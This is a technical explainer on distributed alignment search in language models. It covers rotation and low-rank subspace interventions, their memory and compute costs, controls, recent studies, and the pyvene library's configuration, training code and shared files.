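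When a programmer assigns a square starting matrix, PyTorch checks whether it is orthogonal and applies a QR decomposition if it isn't. The check allows each entry of RᵀR to differ from its correct value of 0 or 1 by up to 10 · d · ε, where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent. For d = 4,096, this tolerance is 0.005 in 32-bit numbers, but 320 in bfloat16, where ε is 0.0078. PyTorch would therefore accept almost any bfloat16 matrix as orthogonal and store it as B. If B isn't orthogonal, R = B exp(A) won't be orthogonal at any point in training. Creating the starting matrix in 32-bit numbers, or making it orthogonal beforehand, avoids the problem.

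### BLOOM-176B and ten tokens of Alpaca

Wu and colleagues consider how far a full rotation could scale beyond Alpaca. BLOOM-176B has a hidden dimension of 14,336, so a rotation for one token has 205 million entries. They consider this feasible if the model is split over several GPUs and the rotation matrix has a GPU to itself, though they don't report trying it. They also consider rotating ten Alpaca tokens together, which requires a rotation with 40,960 dimensions and about 1.6 billion entries. They write that an A100 could not hold even the trainable rotation, because computing the exponential requires several copies of the matrix.

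The memory for both cases follows from the size of one copy. With 32-bit numbers:

| | BLOOM-176B, one token | Alpaca, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the matrix | 0.8 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Trained matrix, gradient and Adam's two averages | 3.3 GB | 27 GB |
| B and the four matrices that PyTorch creates in steps 1 to 4 | 4.1 GB | 34 GB |
| Total | 7.4 GB | 60 GB |

The 27 GB that the optimizer needs for the ten-token rotation would fit on either version of the A100, which has 40 or 80 GB, so temporary copies must account for the rest. The 80 GB version has room for fewer than three copies beyond the 60 GB in the table, so the estimate of Wu and colleagues is plausible if the exponential and its backward pass need at least three more copies at the same time. If the program stored the rotation in 16-bit numbers, the memory needed would halve, and it is less clear that 80 GB would be too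 little.

More GPU memory would not reduce the computation. The number of operations in the exponential grows with the cube of the dimension, so ten tokens require a thousand times as many as one. A single exponential for ten tokens would take as many operations as running Alpaca on about 1,200 prompts, whereas the model's own computation in an update is equivalent to about 130. For one token of BLOOM-176B, an exponential takes about as many operations as running the model on two 80-token prompts. Moving to a wider model is therefore much less of a problem than covering several tokens with one rotation.

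### DartQuant and its QR scheme

*DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains rotations for a different purpose, to make quantisation easier. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which must cover the whole range of the activations. A few extreme coordinates stretch that range so much that the others become almost indistinguishable. Rotating the activations spreads the extremes over many coordinates, and a matching change to the weights keeps the model's output the same before rounding.

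SpinQuant, an earlier method, trains such rotations by backpropagating from the output through the whole model. It uses Cayley SGD, an optimizer that updates R directly while keeping it close to orthogonal. Shao and colleagues estimate that Cayley SGD adds about 6d³ multiplications to every step, while their QR scheme adds 4/3 d³. Their derivation for QR gives only 2/3 d³, because it counts one multiplication where a reflection needs two. The 4/3 d³ figure is correct for the decomposition itself, but it excludes the backward pass through the decomposition.

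DartQuant runs the model on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, keeps a sample of the activations and trains R on this sample alone. Each step computes R from Z by QR decomposition, rotates the activations and lowers the Whip loss, which is the sum of exp(−|xᵢ|) over the rotated coordinates xᵢ. For example, rotating the vector (4, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 2.83) and lowers the loss from 1.02 to 0.12. Lowering the loss moves small coordinates away from zero, and the large ones shrink because a rotation cannot change the vector's length.

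Shao and colleagues compared the cost of training the rotations on A800 GPUs:

| Model | Measure | SpinQuant | DartQuant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPU-hours | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 7B | Memory (GiB) | 20.0 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| 70B | GPU-hours | 42.9 | 0.91 | 47 |
| 70B | Memory (GiB) | 238.9 | 23.5 | 10 |

They also trained the rotations for the 70B model in 2.9 hours on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-2 70B averaged 69.0% on nine tasks, compared with 68.6% for SpinQuant and 69.5% for the original model.

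QR contributes only a small part of the 47-fold speed-up. In a direct comparison with the same loss, 100 steps took 5.7 hours with QR and 8.2 hours with Cayley SGD, so QR was 1.4 times faster. Shao and colleagues also report that six steps with QR achieved as much as 100 with Cayley SGD, and give a combined speed-up of 41, but their figures give about 24 (100/6 × 1.44). DartQuant saves more time, and most of the memory, by not training through the model. The weights of a 70B model take 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a run that needs 23.5 GiB can keep only a fraction of them on the GPU at once.

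DAS could replace the exponential and its temporary copies with the QR scheme, which works with any optimizer and wouldn't change the DAS objective. The time this would save is unknown because Shao and colleagues compared QR with Cayley SGD, not PyTorch's exponential. The faster convergence may also depend on the Whip loss.

The larger saving wouldn't carry over to DAS, because the DAS loss depends on the model's output, so every training step has to run the layers above the swap. A version of the Whip loss for DAS would need some property of the activations alone that shows which directions carry the variable, and finding those directions is the purpose of the training.

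Training through the model also makes overfitting more likely. Shao and colleagues quantised Llama-2 7B with rotations trained in this way and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity was 38.2 when the rotations were trained on the same collection but 45.1 when the training text came from Wikipedia. With DartQuant, it was between 42.6 and 43.0 for all three training sets they tried. DAS can't avoid this risk, which is another reason to test a trained rotation on new kinds of prompts, as Wu and colleagues did.

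DAS can, however, avoid recomputing the activations below the swap in every epoch, because they don't depend on R. For a swap at layer 15 of Alpaca, a program could save the layer's output for all 80 tokens of each base prompt, along with one vector for each source prompt. For 20,000 pairs, this takes about 13 GB, which can be kept in ordinary memory or on disk. The program would then run only the layers above the swap in the second and third epochs, cutting the model's work over the whole run by about a third.

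## Training only a few directions: the low-rank intervention

The low-rank intervention fixes the rank k before training, instead of learning it as Boundless DAS does, so it leaves out the d − k columns of R that the swap does not use.

### From a full rotation to k columns

Write R = [U V], where U contains the k columns whose coordinates the intervention swaps and V contains the rest. After the swap, the first k coordinates are Uᵀh_source and the others are Vᵀh_base. Multiplying by R gives

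UUᵀh_source + VVᵀh_base

R is orthogonal, so RRᵀ = UUᵀ + VVᵀ is the identity matrix I, and VVᵀ = I − UUᵀ. Substituting this removes V:

h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

A program therefore doesn't need to store or train V. *What is DAS doing?* describes the result as a low-rank projection, in which UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace and I − UUᵀ keeps everything else. The program should multiply by Uᵀ first and then by U, because computing UUᵀ beforehand would produce a d × d matrix and lose the saving.

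The four-dimensional example from the first section had the base (5, 0, −1, −2), the source (5, 0, 1, 4) and the swapped columns r₁ = ½ (1, 1, 1, 1) and r₂ = ½ (1, −1, 1, −1). The low-rank form goes through these steps:

1. Subtracting the base from the source gives (0, 0, 2, 6).
2. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives ½ (2 + 6) = 4 and ½ (2 − 6) = −2.
3. Multiplying by U gives 4r₁ − 2r₂ = (1, 3, 1, 3).
4. Adding this to the base gives (6, 3, 0, 1), the same result as with the full rotation.

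### Only the subspace matters

For a fixed k, the two forms can express the same interventions. Every full rotation contains a U, and any d × k matrix with orthonormal columns can be extended to a full rotation by adding perpendicular columns of length one. Training the two forms could still lead to different subspaces, because Adam's steps depend on how the intervention is parameterized.

Many matrices U also give the same intervention. If Q is a k × k orthogonal matrix, then

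(UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

so rotating the columns within their subspace changes nothing. In the example, (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 span the same plane as r₁ and r₂, and they make the swap easier to understand. The first and third neurons differ between source and base by 0 and 2, and both change by the average, 1. The second and fourth differ by 0 and 6, and both change by 3. This is again (1, 3, 1, 3).

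The individual columns of a trained U therefore have no meaning of their own. Two training runs can find the same subspace with different columns, so comparing the runs requires UUᵀ.

The number of free parameters follows from the same argument. U has dk entries. Orthonormality imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions, and rotations within the subspace account for another k(k − 1)/2 parameters that have no effect. This leaves

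dk − k² = k(d − k)

For d = 4,096 and k = 64, the formula gives 258,048 parameters, or 3% of the 8.4 million independent parameters of a full rotation. The other 97% only rotate columns within U or within V. For k = d, the formula gives zero, because swapping every coordinate copies the whole source activation whatever R is.

The columns do not have to be orthonormal. *What is DAS doing?* gives the general projection A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, which works for any d × k matrix A with independent columns. AᵀA is only k × k, so inverting it at every step takes much less computation than inverting a full R. For k = 1, AᵀA is a single number, the squared length of the column.

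### How much smaller the intervention gets

The number of trained entries grows in proportion to d for a fixed rank, and with the square of d for a full rotation:

| Hidden dimension d | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 16.8 million |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 524,288 | 1.05 million | 67.1 million |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 1.05 million | 2.10 million | 268 million |

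The table shows the computation required when d = 4,096. The swap takes 2dk multiplications per token in the low-rank form and 3d² with a full rotation. The last column is based on PyTorch's default formulas: Householder reflections for tall matrices and the matrix exponential for square ones.

| Rank | File size (32-bit) | Multiplications per swap | Multiplications to keep the columns orthonormal |
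|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 KB | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 1.0 MB | 0.5 million | 17 million |
| 128 | 2.1 MB | 1.0 million | 66 million |
| Full rotation | 67 MB | 50 million | 690 billion |

These large ratios make little difference to a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model. On Alpaca, the full rotation takes about 2% as much memory as the model's weights, and its exponentials add 4% to 12% to the model's own computation, not counting their backward pass. Avoiding the exponentials would shorten a 90-minute run by about three to ten minutes, or somewhat more.

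The figures above are calculated, not measured. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call the low-rank intervention more efficient than the full one in *pyvene*, the paper that presents the library, but give no timings. Wu (2023) times a low-rank run in *Trainable Interventions*, another of the library's tutorials. The run trains one direction in a version of GPT-2 that completes lines of five words with True or False according to a rule. Ten epochs took 94 seconds, and swapping along this direction gave the predicted answer in about 97.6% of test cases. The tutorial includes no full rotation for comparison. It also intervenes at an easy location, the last token at layer 11, the top layer of the standard GPT-2. The model computes its answer directly from that activation, so a direction that separates True from False almost certainly exists there.

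### Many locations and several tokens

The memory saving matters more when a program trains many interventions at once. Suppose it covers 32 layers and 12 tokens of Alpaca, or 384 locations. Full rotations, with their gradients and Adam's averages, would take 103 GB, more than an A100 holds. At rank 64 they would take 1.6 GB, and at rank 1 only 25 MB. The trained files shrink in the same proportion, so the 1,008 runs of the main Alpaca sweep would produce about 1 GB of files at rank 64, compared with 68 GB for full rotations.

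Low rank does not reduce the number of times the model has to run. If each location is swapped separately, one source run can supply the activations for all of them, but the layers above the swap have to run again for each location. A single run of those layers is enough only if the intervention swaps several locations at once, which tests whether they carry the variable together.

Low rank also makes it possible to train one subspace over several tokens. For ten Alpaca tokens, a rank-64 matrix has 2.6 million entries and takes 42 MB of memory, including its gradient and averages, whereas the full rotation needs at least 60 GB.

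PyTorch's standard procedure would undo much of this saving, because the fixed matrix B keeps its full size, which is 6.7 GB for the ten tokens and 26 GB for the 384 locations. A file that includes B is also as large as one for a full rotation. To keep the saving, a programmer has to switch B off, which may slow convergence.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* pools the activations of a multi-token phrase into one vector and trains a single direction on it, so the number of parameters stays at d. The disadvantage is that the whole phrase shares one direction, whereas a joint subspace can use different directions for each token.

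### Gender in Pythia-6.9B

Wu and colleagues demonstrate a sweep at rank 1 on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers and d = 4,096. The task is to continue sentences such as "John walked because" with "he" or "she". The names come from a list of 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model predicts the right pronoun every time.

A one-dimensional subspace was trained at every layer for each of three token positions. The intervention replaces the base input's component in that subspace with the source input's. If the source has a male name and the base a female one, this swap should make the model say "he". The 96 interventions have 393,216 trained entries in total, about 2% of the entries in a single full rotation.

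Wu and colleagues trained linear probes at the same locations. These classifiers predict the gender from the activation without changing anything in the model. The probes reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but the interventions succeeded at far fewer locations. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can be accurate even on activations that play no causal role in the task.

The small number of names makes the probes' success even less informative. If only the name varies, each location produces at most 57 different activations. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can separate 57 points into almost any two groups, including random ones. Testing the probes on names absent from training would rule out this explanation for their success.

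A one-dimensional subspace has nearly as many free parameters, 4,095, but intervening on it has to change the output through the model's own upper layers. Late in the model, the activation at the name may still encode gender after later positions have copied it. A probe can then read gender from that activation even though no swap there can change the pronoun.

The gender imbalance in the names also raises the baselines for IIA. If both names in a pair are drawn at random from the list, an intervention that does nothing scores 71%, because the source and base names usually have the same gender. One that always produces "he" scores 82%. Using only pairs with different genders, half in each direction, would lower these baselines to 0% and 50%.

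### Choosing the rank

The drawback of low rank is that the researcher has to choose k before training. To do so, the researcher can train at several ranks, for example 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and take the smallest one beyond which IIA on held-out pairs stops rising.

On Alpaca, five low-rank training runs with the same data would take about seven hours, compared with 1.5 hours for one Boundless DAS run, because the frozen model accounts for most of the computation at any rank. A program that trains all five together could share the source run and the lower layers of the base run. With a swap at layer 15, these make up half of the model's computation, so the total would fall to about three times that of one training run. A single low-rank training run takes slightly less time than a Boundless run, but trying even two values of k would take about 2.1 hours if the program trains them together.

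The five runs would provide more information, however. They show how IIA depends on k, whereas Boundless DAS returns a single width that may also depend on the temperature schedule and the boundary's learning rate. The two approaches could be combined by training a matrix U with, say, 512 columns and applying the movable boundary only to those. The intervention would be

h_base + U [ m ∘ Uᵀ(h_source − h_base) ]

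where m contains the weights from Boundless DAS. This has an eighth of the entries of a full rotation on Alpaca. The successful boundaries there settled at roughly 200 to 400 coordinates, so 512 would have been enough. A boundary that stayed close to 512 would suggest that the limit was too low.

The number of values a variable can take gives a first guess for k. Wu's tutorial uses one direction because True and False can lie at opposite ends of a line. A variable with m values may need up to m − 1 directions, since m points span at most that many dimensions. But a model could represent a variable along different directions in different contexts, and then even a two-valued variable needs more than one direction.

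The Alpaca result does not show how many directions are needed to represent "above the lower bound". The published objective does not reward small subspaces, so the boundary may have stopped moving while the subspace still included far more coordinates than necessary.

Too large a rank lowers IIA only for some kinds of pairs. In price tagging, the right answer after the swap can differ from the answers to both prompts, so a subspace that also copies the other variable produces errors. In the Pythia experiment, the right answer is always the source's pronoun, so copying the whole activation can also succeed, and IIA can stay high even when k is too large. In experiments like this one, success at rank 1 is therefore much stronger evidence than success at rank 1,000.

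### Ranks in four studies from 2026

Recent studies have mostly used very small ranks. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond to invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". The model must identify the drug from options that include the class suggested by the ending and "non-existent drug". Mo and colleagues pair two invented names with the same ending, one that the model treats as real and one that it labels non-existent. They look for a direction at the last token of the name that changes one response into the other.

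In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) study questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which models often still answer "Madrid". They train one subspace for the category of the answer (a city, a person, a religion or a sport) and another for the choice within each category. The remaining entries in the table are *The Geometry of Metaphor* and the multilingual syntax study, both introduced earlier.

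| Subject | Models | Rank | Training | Controls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1 | 1,024 pairs in each of 10 epochs, per layer | Random direction, ineffective layer, difference of means | 45% of answers flip at the best layers |
| Negation | Four models, 4B to 12B | 4 | Up to 3,000 steps with four pairs each; 720 test pairs | Five random subspaces of rank 4, full swap | Preference shifts by 9–45% within a category |
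| Metaphor | Seven models, 7B to 72B | 16 or 32 | 1,000 steps | Subspaces for single domains, training sets of equal size | IIA of 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Syntax in 15 languages | Four models, 1B to 3.4B | 1 | 100 steps with four pairs each; 100 test pairs | Unrelated answer words, other constructions | Directions transfer between languages |

The results are on different scales. In the negation study, 0% means that the swap has no effect, and 100% means that the model prefers the source's answer over the base's as strongly as it does on the source prompt. The syntax study measures how much the probability of the source's answer rises and how much the probability of the base's answer falls.

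The studies also allocate computation differently. Mo and colleagues trained at all 32 layers but at only one rank. *The Geometry of Metaphor* chose one layer per model by swapping complete activations, which required no training, and then tried ranks 16 and 32 at that layer. Rank 16 was better for four of the models, and rank 32 was better for Mistral 7B and the two models with 70 billion parameters or more. Yoon and colleagues compared layers in runs of 200 steps and then trained for longer.

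Short training saves far more computation than low rank does. Each run in the syntax study used 400 pairs, whereas a run on Alpaca processed 60,000 over three epochs, so the syntax study could train at 150 locations with as many pairs as the Alpaca study used for one. Training fewer parameters may make such short runs possible, but these studies also chose simpler variables.

Four directions seem to be enough for some variables and too few for others. For names of people in Gemma 3 4B, the rank-4 swap shifted the preference by 30%, while replacing the whole activation shifted it by 92%. For cities, the figures were 30% and 35%. The gap may be larger for people because four dimensions can't represent hundreds of them. However, the comparison is imperfect because the layers were different and a full swap also copies everything else in the activation. Yoon and colleagues later trained at higher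 ranks, but kept rank 4, which they had chosen in advance, for this comparison.

### Controls at low rank

A random subspace is a weak control when k is small, because on average it contains only k/d of the squared length of the difference between source and base. For k = 4 and d = 4,096, the swap moves the activation by about 3% of the distance to the source, so it can hardly change the output. In the negation study, random subspaces shifted the preference within a category by at most 0.4%. Beating this control shows that the trained directions have more effect than random ones, but almost any direction in which the two activations differ noticeably would beat it too.

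Mo and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by adding multiples of the direction to the activation instead of swapping, so that the random direction changed the activation by as much as the trained one. At layer 8, the trained direction turned 76% of rejected names into accepted ones and 84% of accepted names into rejected ones. A random direction had almost no effect, and the same was true of a direction trained at layer 23, where swapping had failed.

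Their third control was the average difference between the activations of accepted and rejected names, which requires no training. It turned 30% of the rejected names into accepted ones, so training was worthwhile here. The benefit of training is less clear for metaphor. *The Geometry of Metaphor* tried to correct wrong answers by moving activations towards the average for the right label. In four of the seven models, doing this only within the trained subspace corrected more answers than adding the difference of means, and in the other three it corrected fewer.

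Intervening along a trained direction can also change the output at a location that the model does not use for the variable. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for female names and 1 for male names, but later layers use only the second, which is 0 for every name. Let U = (1, 1)/√2, with a female base (−1, 0) and a male source (1, 0). The source minus the base is (2, 0), which projects onto U as (1, 1), so the swap changes the base to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which can change the output even though that coordinate did not encode gender. Such a direction would lower the training loss.

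Replacing the complete activation exposes this error, because it produces (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the output unchanged. A low-rank swap that works where the full swap fails is therefore suspicious. In the drug study, full swaps between names with real endings and names with invented endings had their strongest effect at layers 6 to 8. The trained direction worked best at nearby layers, 7 to 10, which makes the result more credible.

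The negation study is harder to judge in this respect. In three of its four models, swapping four dimensions shifted the answer's category more than swapping the complete activation did (104% versus 68% in Qwen3.5-9B, for example). Yoon and colleagues point out that a full swap can also disturb other useful information, which would explain the difference without any error of this kind. They also checked that swapping the category subspace between two prompts of the same category shifted the model's preference between answers by only 1% to 5%.

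The syntax study tests whether its directions are specific to the grammar. A direction trained on singular and plural subjects should affect whether the model chooses "is" or "are", but not its choice between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than the effect on such unrelated words or on other constructions, and it was strongest between languages with similar syntax. A direction that only pushed the model towards a particular English word would not produce this pattern.

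### Does low rank reduce overfitting?

Fewer parameters should make it harder to memorise the training pairs. Dalton's rotation had 8,200 free parameters per training pair, and the Alpaca study's had 420. The syntax study's single direction in Llama-3.2-3B, where d is 3,072, had about eight per pair. It worked on held-out pairs and in other languages. This is encouraging, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute its success to its low rank.

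*The Geometry of Metaphor* shows that a subspace of rank 16 can still generalize poorly to new examples. It compares subspaces trained separately on eight domains, such as temperature and taste, with one trained on all eight together. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the pooled subspace did better on new examples in every domain. For adjectives of depth, its IIA was 0.91, compared with 0.34 for the subspace trained on depth alone.

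The smallest domain had 255 training examples, and a rank-16 subspace in this model has 65,280 free parameters, so overfitting is a plausible cause. The pooled subspace also had more training data. In Gemma 2 9B, when the researchers cut its training set to the size of the smallest domain's, it still did as well or better in six of the eight domains, so the variety of the examples seems to matter as well as their number. *The Geometry of Metaphor* presents the result as evidence that the models have a general concept of metaphor.

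A direct test would be to train interventions of several ranks at the same location on the same pairs, then compare IIA on the training pairs with IIA on new ones. If low rank reduces overfitting, the gap between the two should widen as k increases. Training Boundless DAS on the same pairs could show whether a full rotation that ends up with a small subspace overfits more than a matrix with only k columns from the start.

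## pyvene: specifying, training and sharing interventions

All the interventions described so far need much the same code to swap activations and train the subspace. pyvene, the library that Wu and colleagues presented in 2024, provides this code for PyTorch models.

### Code written for one project

PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any module of a network. PyTorch calls the hook each time the module runs, and the hook can read or replace the module's output. Two hooks are enough for a swap. The first saves an activation during the source run, and the second writes it over the matching activation during the base run.

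Before pyvene, researchers often wrote such hooks for a single project. Wu and colleagues describe such code as hard to extend, maintain and share, and give the original DAS code as an example. Models name their modules differently. GPT-2 keeps its layers in a list called `h` and LLaMA in `model.layers`, so hooks written for one don't work on the other. Project code also tends to mix the choices that define an experiment, such as the layer and the rank, with the code that carries it out, so another researcher has to read all of it to find out what the intervention swapped.

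Wu and colleagues found that many existing general-purpose libraries handled only single interventions or only transformers, and that the more capable ones required a lot of code and expertise. They wanted a standard format for describing interventions that would work across architectures and that researchers could save to a file and share.

### Configuration, wrapper and call

A researcher using pyvene first writes a configuration, a set of named fields for each intervention. These are the fields that matter most for a low-rank intervention:

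| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `layer` | 8 | Layer to intervene on, counting from 0 |
| `component` | `block_output` | Part of the layer; here, the residual stream after it |
| `unit` | `pos` | Kind of location; here, token positions |
| `max_number_of_units` | 1 | Number of positions that the intervention covers |
| `low_rank_dimension` | 4 | Rank k |
| `intervention_type` | `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` | Formula that computes the new activation |

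The second step is to wrap the model in `IntervenableModel`, which takes the configuration and an ordinary PyTorch model. The model's code stays the same. For each supported model class, a built-in table maps `block_output` to a module. The wrapper attaches getter hooks to that module to save activations and setter hooks to overwrite them.

For other models, the researcher can give the module's path directly or add entries to the table. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) adds entries for Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model. Its entry for `attention_input` attaches the hook to the attention layer's output, which looks like a mistake. A program with a wrong entry may run without an error message and intervene in the wrong place, so it is worth comparing an activation collected through the new entry with the same activation read by an ordinary hook.

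Finally, the researcher calls the wrapped model with a base, one or more sources and the token positions to swap. The call returns the output of the modified base run and, if requested, the output of the unmodified run.

Position numbers start at 0, so in "The capital of Spain is", position 3 is "Spain", the fourth token, though Wu and colleagues call it the third in their code comments. LLaMA's tokenizer normally adds a start token before the text, which moves "Spain" to position 4.

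### One training step

The following sketch trains a subspace of rank 4 in GPT-2, which has 12 layers and d = 768:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "low_rank_dimension": 4,
    "intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention,
})
wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
wrapped.disable_model_gradients()
adam = torch.optim.Adam(wrapped.get_trainable_parameters(), lr=0.001)

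for base, source, answer in pairs:
    _, swapped = wrapped(base, [source],
                         unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
    loss = cross_entropy(swapped.logits[:, -1], answer)
    loss.backward()
    adam.step()
    adam.zero_grad()
```

Suppose the base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is", so the answer after the swap should be "Rome". One pass through the loop does the following:

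1. The wrapper runs GPT-2 on the source. The getter hook at layer 8 saves the 768 numbers at "Italy".
2. The wrapper runs GPT-2 on the base. When layer 8 finishes, the setter hook passes the vector at "Spain" and the saved vector to the intervention, which computes h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base). The hook writes the result back. As *What is DAS doing?* points out, pyvene uses this projection instead of literally exchanging rotated coordinates.
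3. Layers 9 to 11 process the modified activations, and the code compares the prediction with "Rome".
4. The gradient travels back through layers 11 to 9 to the matrix U. Adam updates its 3,072 trainable numbers, while GPT-2's 124 million weights stay fixed.

The library also has a training function, `train_alignment`. It uses Adam with a linear learning-rate schedule and a default learning rate of 0.001, according to Stanford NLP's reference documentation, *pyvene.models.intervenable base.IntervenableModel*.

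A getter hook only reads an activation, so the source run continues to the last layer unless the program interrupts it. For a swap at layer 15 of Alpaca, this increases the model's computation from about 2 forward passes per pair to about 2.5. Collecting all the source activations once and passing them as `source_representations` avoids the repeated source runs and reduces the computation to about 1.5 forward passes per pair in every epoch after the first.

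### What each type of intervention trains

Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions* lists the library's intervention classes, including several that work in rotated coordinates. The counts below are for d = 4,096:

| Class | What it trains | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `RotatedSpaceIntervention` | Full rotation R | 16.8 million |
| `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` | Matrix U with k columns | 262,144 for k = 64 |
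| `BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention` | R and a movable boundary | 16.8 million |
| `SigmoidMaskRotatedSpaceIntervention` | R and a weight for each rotated coordinate | 16.8 million |
| `SigmoidMaskIntervention` | A weight for each neuron, without a rotation | 4,096 |
| `PCARotatedSpaceIntervention` | Nothing | 0 |

Boundless DAS swaps a contiguous range of coordinates, whereas the masked rotation can include coordinate 7 and leave out coordinate 6. The mask doesn't allow any additional subspaces, because R can always place the chosen directions next to each other, but it may change which subspace training finds.

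The mask without a rotation can show whether a rotation is needed. If swapping a selection of neurons achieves the same IIA on new pairs as a trained rotation, there is no need to assume that the variable lies along directions other than those of individual neurons.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most. It doesn't use the model's output, so it requires no training through the model. The researcher only has to choose which directions to swap. The library can also swap features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

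### Several sources in one experiment

Some hypotheses require activations from more than one source. For example, in price tagging, one source could supply "above the lower bound" and another "below the upper bound". If the two matrices were trained independently, their subspaces could overlap, and the second swap would then overwrite part of the first.

pyvene solves this with two settings. The field `subspace_partition` divides the coordinates into blocks, and `intervention_link_key` makes several interventions share the same trained weights. Two linked interventions can therefore use one rotation R, with the first swapping coordinates 0 to 127 and the second swapping coordinates 128 to 255. The columns of R are perpendicular, so neither swap affects the other's block.

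A third setting, `group_key`, lets several interventions take their activations from the same source. Without it, the researcher has to supply a source for each intervention, even if the sources are identical.

The interventions can run in parallel or in series. Wu and colleagues illustrate both modes with the base "The capital of Spain is" and two sources, "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". In parallel mode, GPT-2 runs on each source separately, and the wrapper then makes both changes in a single run on the base. At layer 3, the activation at "language" replaces the one at "capital", and the activation at "Italy" replaces the one at "Spain". If the swaps work as intended, GPT-2 should continue as though the text were "The language of Italy is".

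In serial mode, the wrapper first copies the activation at "language" into the run on the second source, "The capital of Italy is", at layer 3. It then takes the activation at "is" from layer 10 of this modified run and copies it into the base.

In Wu's output, "Italian" is the fourth most likely next word in both modes, with a probability of 3.4% in parallel and 3.6% in serial. There is no figure for the unmodified base to compare this with, so the example illustrates the two modes but is weak evidence that the swaps combine the two facts.

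Both modes need three forward passes here, but training in serial mode can take more memory. If the first swap is trainable, the gradient passes back through layer 11 of the base run and then layers 10 to 4 of the second source run, so PyTorch must keep activations from both runs.

Serial and parallel swaps can be parts of a larger intervention. Wu's tutorial, for example, sets up a low-rank intervention on an attention layer and holds the outputs of the following attention and MLP layers at their original values. The trained direction can then affect later layers only through the residual stream, which makes it possible to train for a variable's direct effect.

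### Interventions during text generation

A language model runs once for each token it generates. An ordinary hook fires on every run and doesn't track which token the model is producing. Recurrent networks have the same problem because they apply the same module at each time step. Wu and colleagues therefore made pyvene's hooks track the time step, so that a user can restrict a hook to a chosen step.

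The pyvene paper demonstrates an intervention on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. At each generation step, the intervention adds 0.3 times the vector for the word "happy" or "sad" to the output of every layer's MLP (its feed-forward part).

The documentation is inconsistent about whether pyvene can intervene on generated tokens. Wu and colleagues write that interventions can apply to any position in the prompt or to any selected generation step. But according to Stanford NLP's description of the `generate` function, it supports only basic interventions in the prompt, and interventions on generated tokens will follow in the next release. In late 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / stanfordnlp/pyvene issues and pull requests* listed an open report titled "Confusion over what generation currently does". Stanford NLP's description may be out of date, since the TinyStories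 example does change the generated text. Anyone who relies on intervening at a particular generation step should use a collection intervention to check that the activations change there and nowhere else.

A DAS experiment often needs to intervene only on prompt tokens, even if the answer has several tokens. Language models usually cache the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. A swap at a prompt token changes the keys and values that the layers above compute for it, and the model can then use them from the cache when it generates each token. With the cache off, the model processes the prompt again for each new token, so the hook has to repeat the swap each time.

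### What a shared file contains

The wrapped model's `save` function writes the configuration and the trained weights to disk, and it can upload them to Hugging Face's public model hub. By default it leaves out the model itself, so the files stay small. One public test configuration contains the following:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 0 and 2 |
| Component and unit | `block_output`, `pos` |
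| Positions per intervention | 1 |
| Rank | 128 for each intervention |
| Type | `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` for both |
| Hidden dimension | 768 for both |
| Mode | `parallel` |
| Version of the `transformers` library | 4.36.2 |

The file also contains a key for each intervention, which links it to a separate file of weights. The two trained matrices have 768 × 128 = 98,304 entries each, or 196,608 in total, which take up 0.8 MB in 32-bit format. Two full rotations would have 1.18 million entries. If the weight files also include the fixed matrix B from PyTorch's parametrisation, each one grows by 2.4 MB, six times the size of the trained matrix.

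A second researcher could not reproduce an experiment from these files alone. Several things are missing:

- **The model.** A hidden dimension of 768 fits both GPT-2 and BERT-base. Fine-tuning can also change what a direction means, so the researcher needs the exact version of the weights.
- **The tokenizer.** The same sentence can split into different tokens, which shifts every position after the first difference.
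- **The token positions.** The configuration records that each intervention covers one position, but the position itself is an argument of the call.
- **The data.** A trained swap still needs sources. Wu acknowledges this and suggests uploading them as a separate dataset. IIA also requires the answers that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.
- **The version of pyvene.** The file records only the version of `transformers`, the Hugging Face library that supplies the model's code.

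Without the pyvene version, even this small file is ambiguous. The file stores each intervention as a list of 12 values without field names, whereas the configuration printed in Wu's tutorial has 13 named fields. The eighth value is 0 for both interventions, which makes no sense for `subspace_partition`, the eighth field in the tutorial. A later version may have inserted a field before it, in which case the 0 is probably the group key and both interventions use the same source. If the 0 were the link key, the interventions would share one matrix and have only 98,304 distinct trained numbers.

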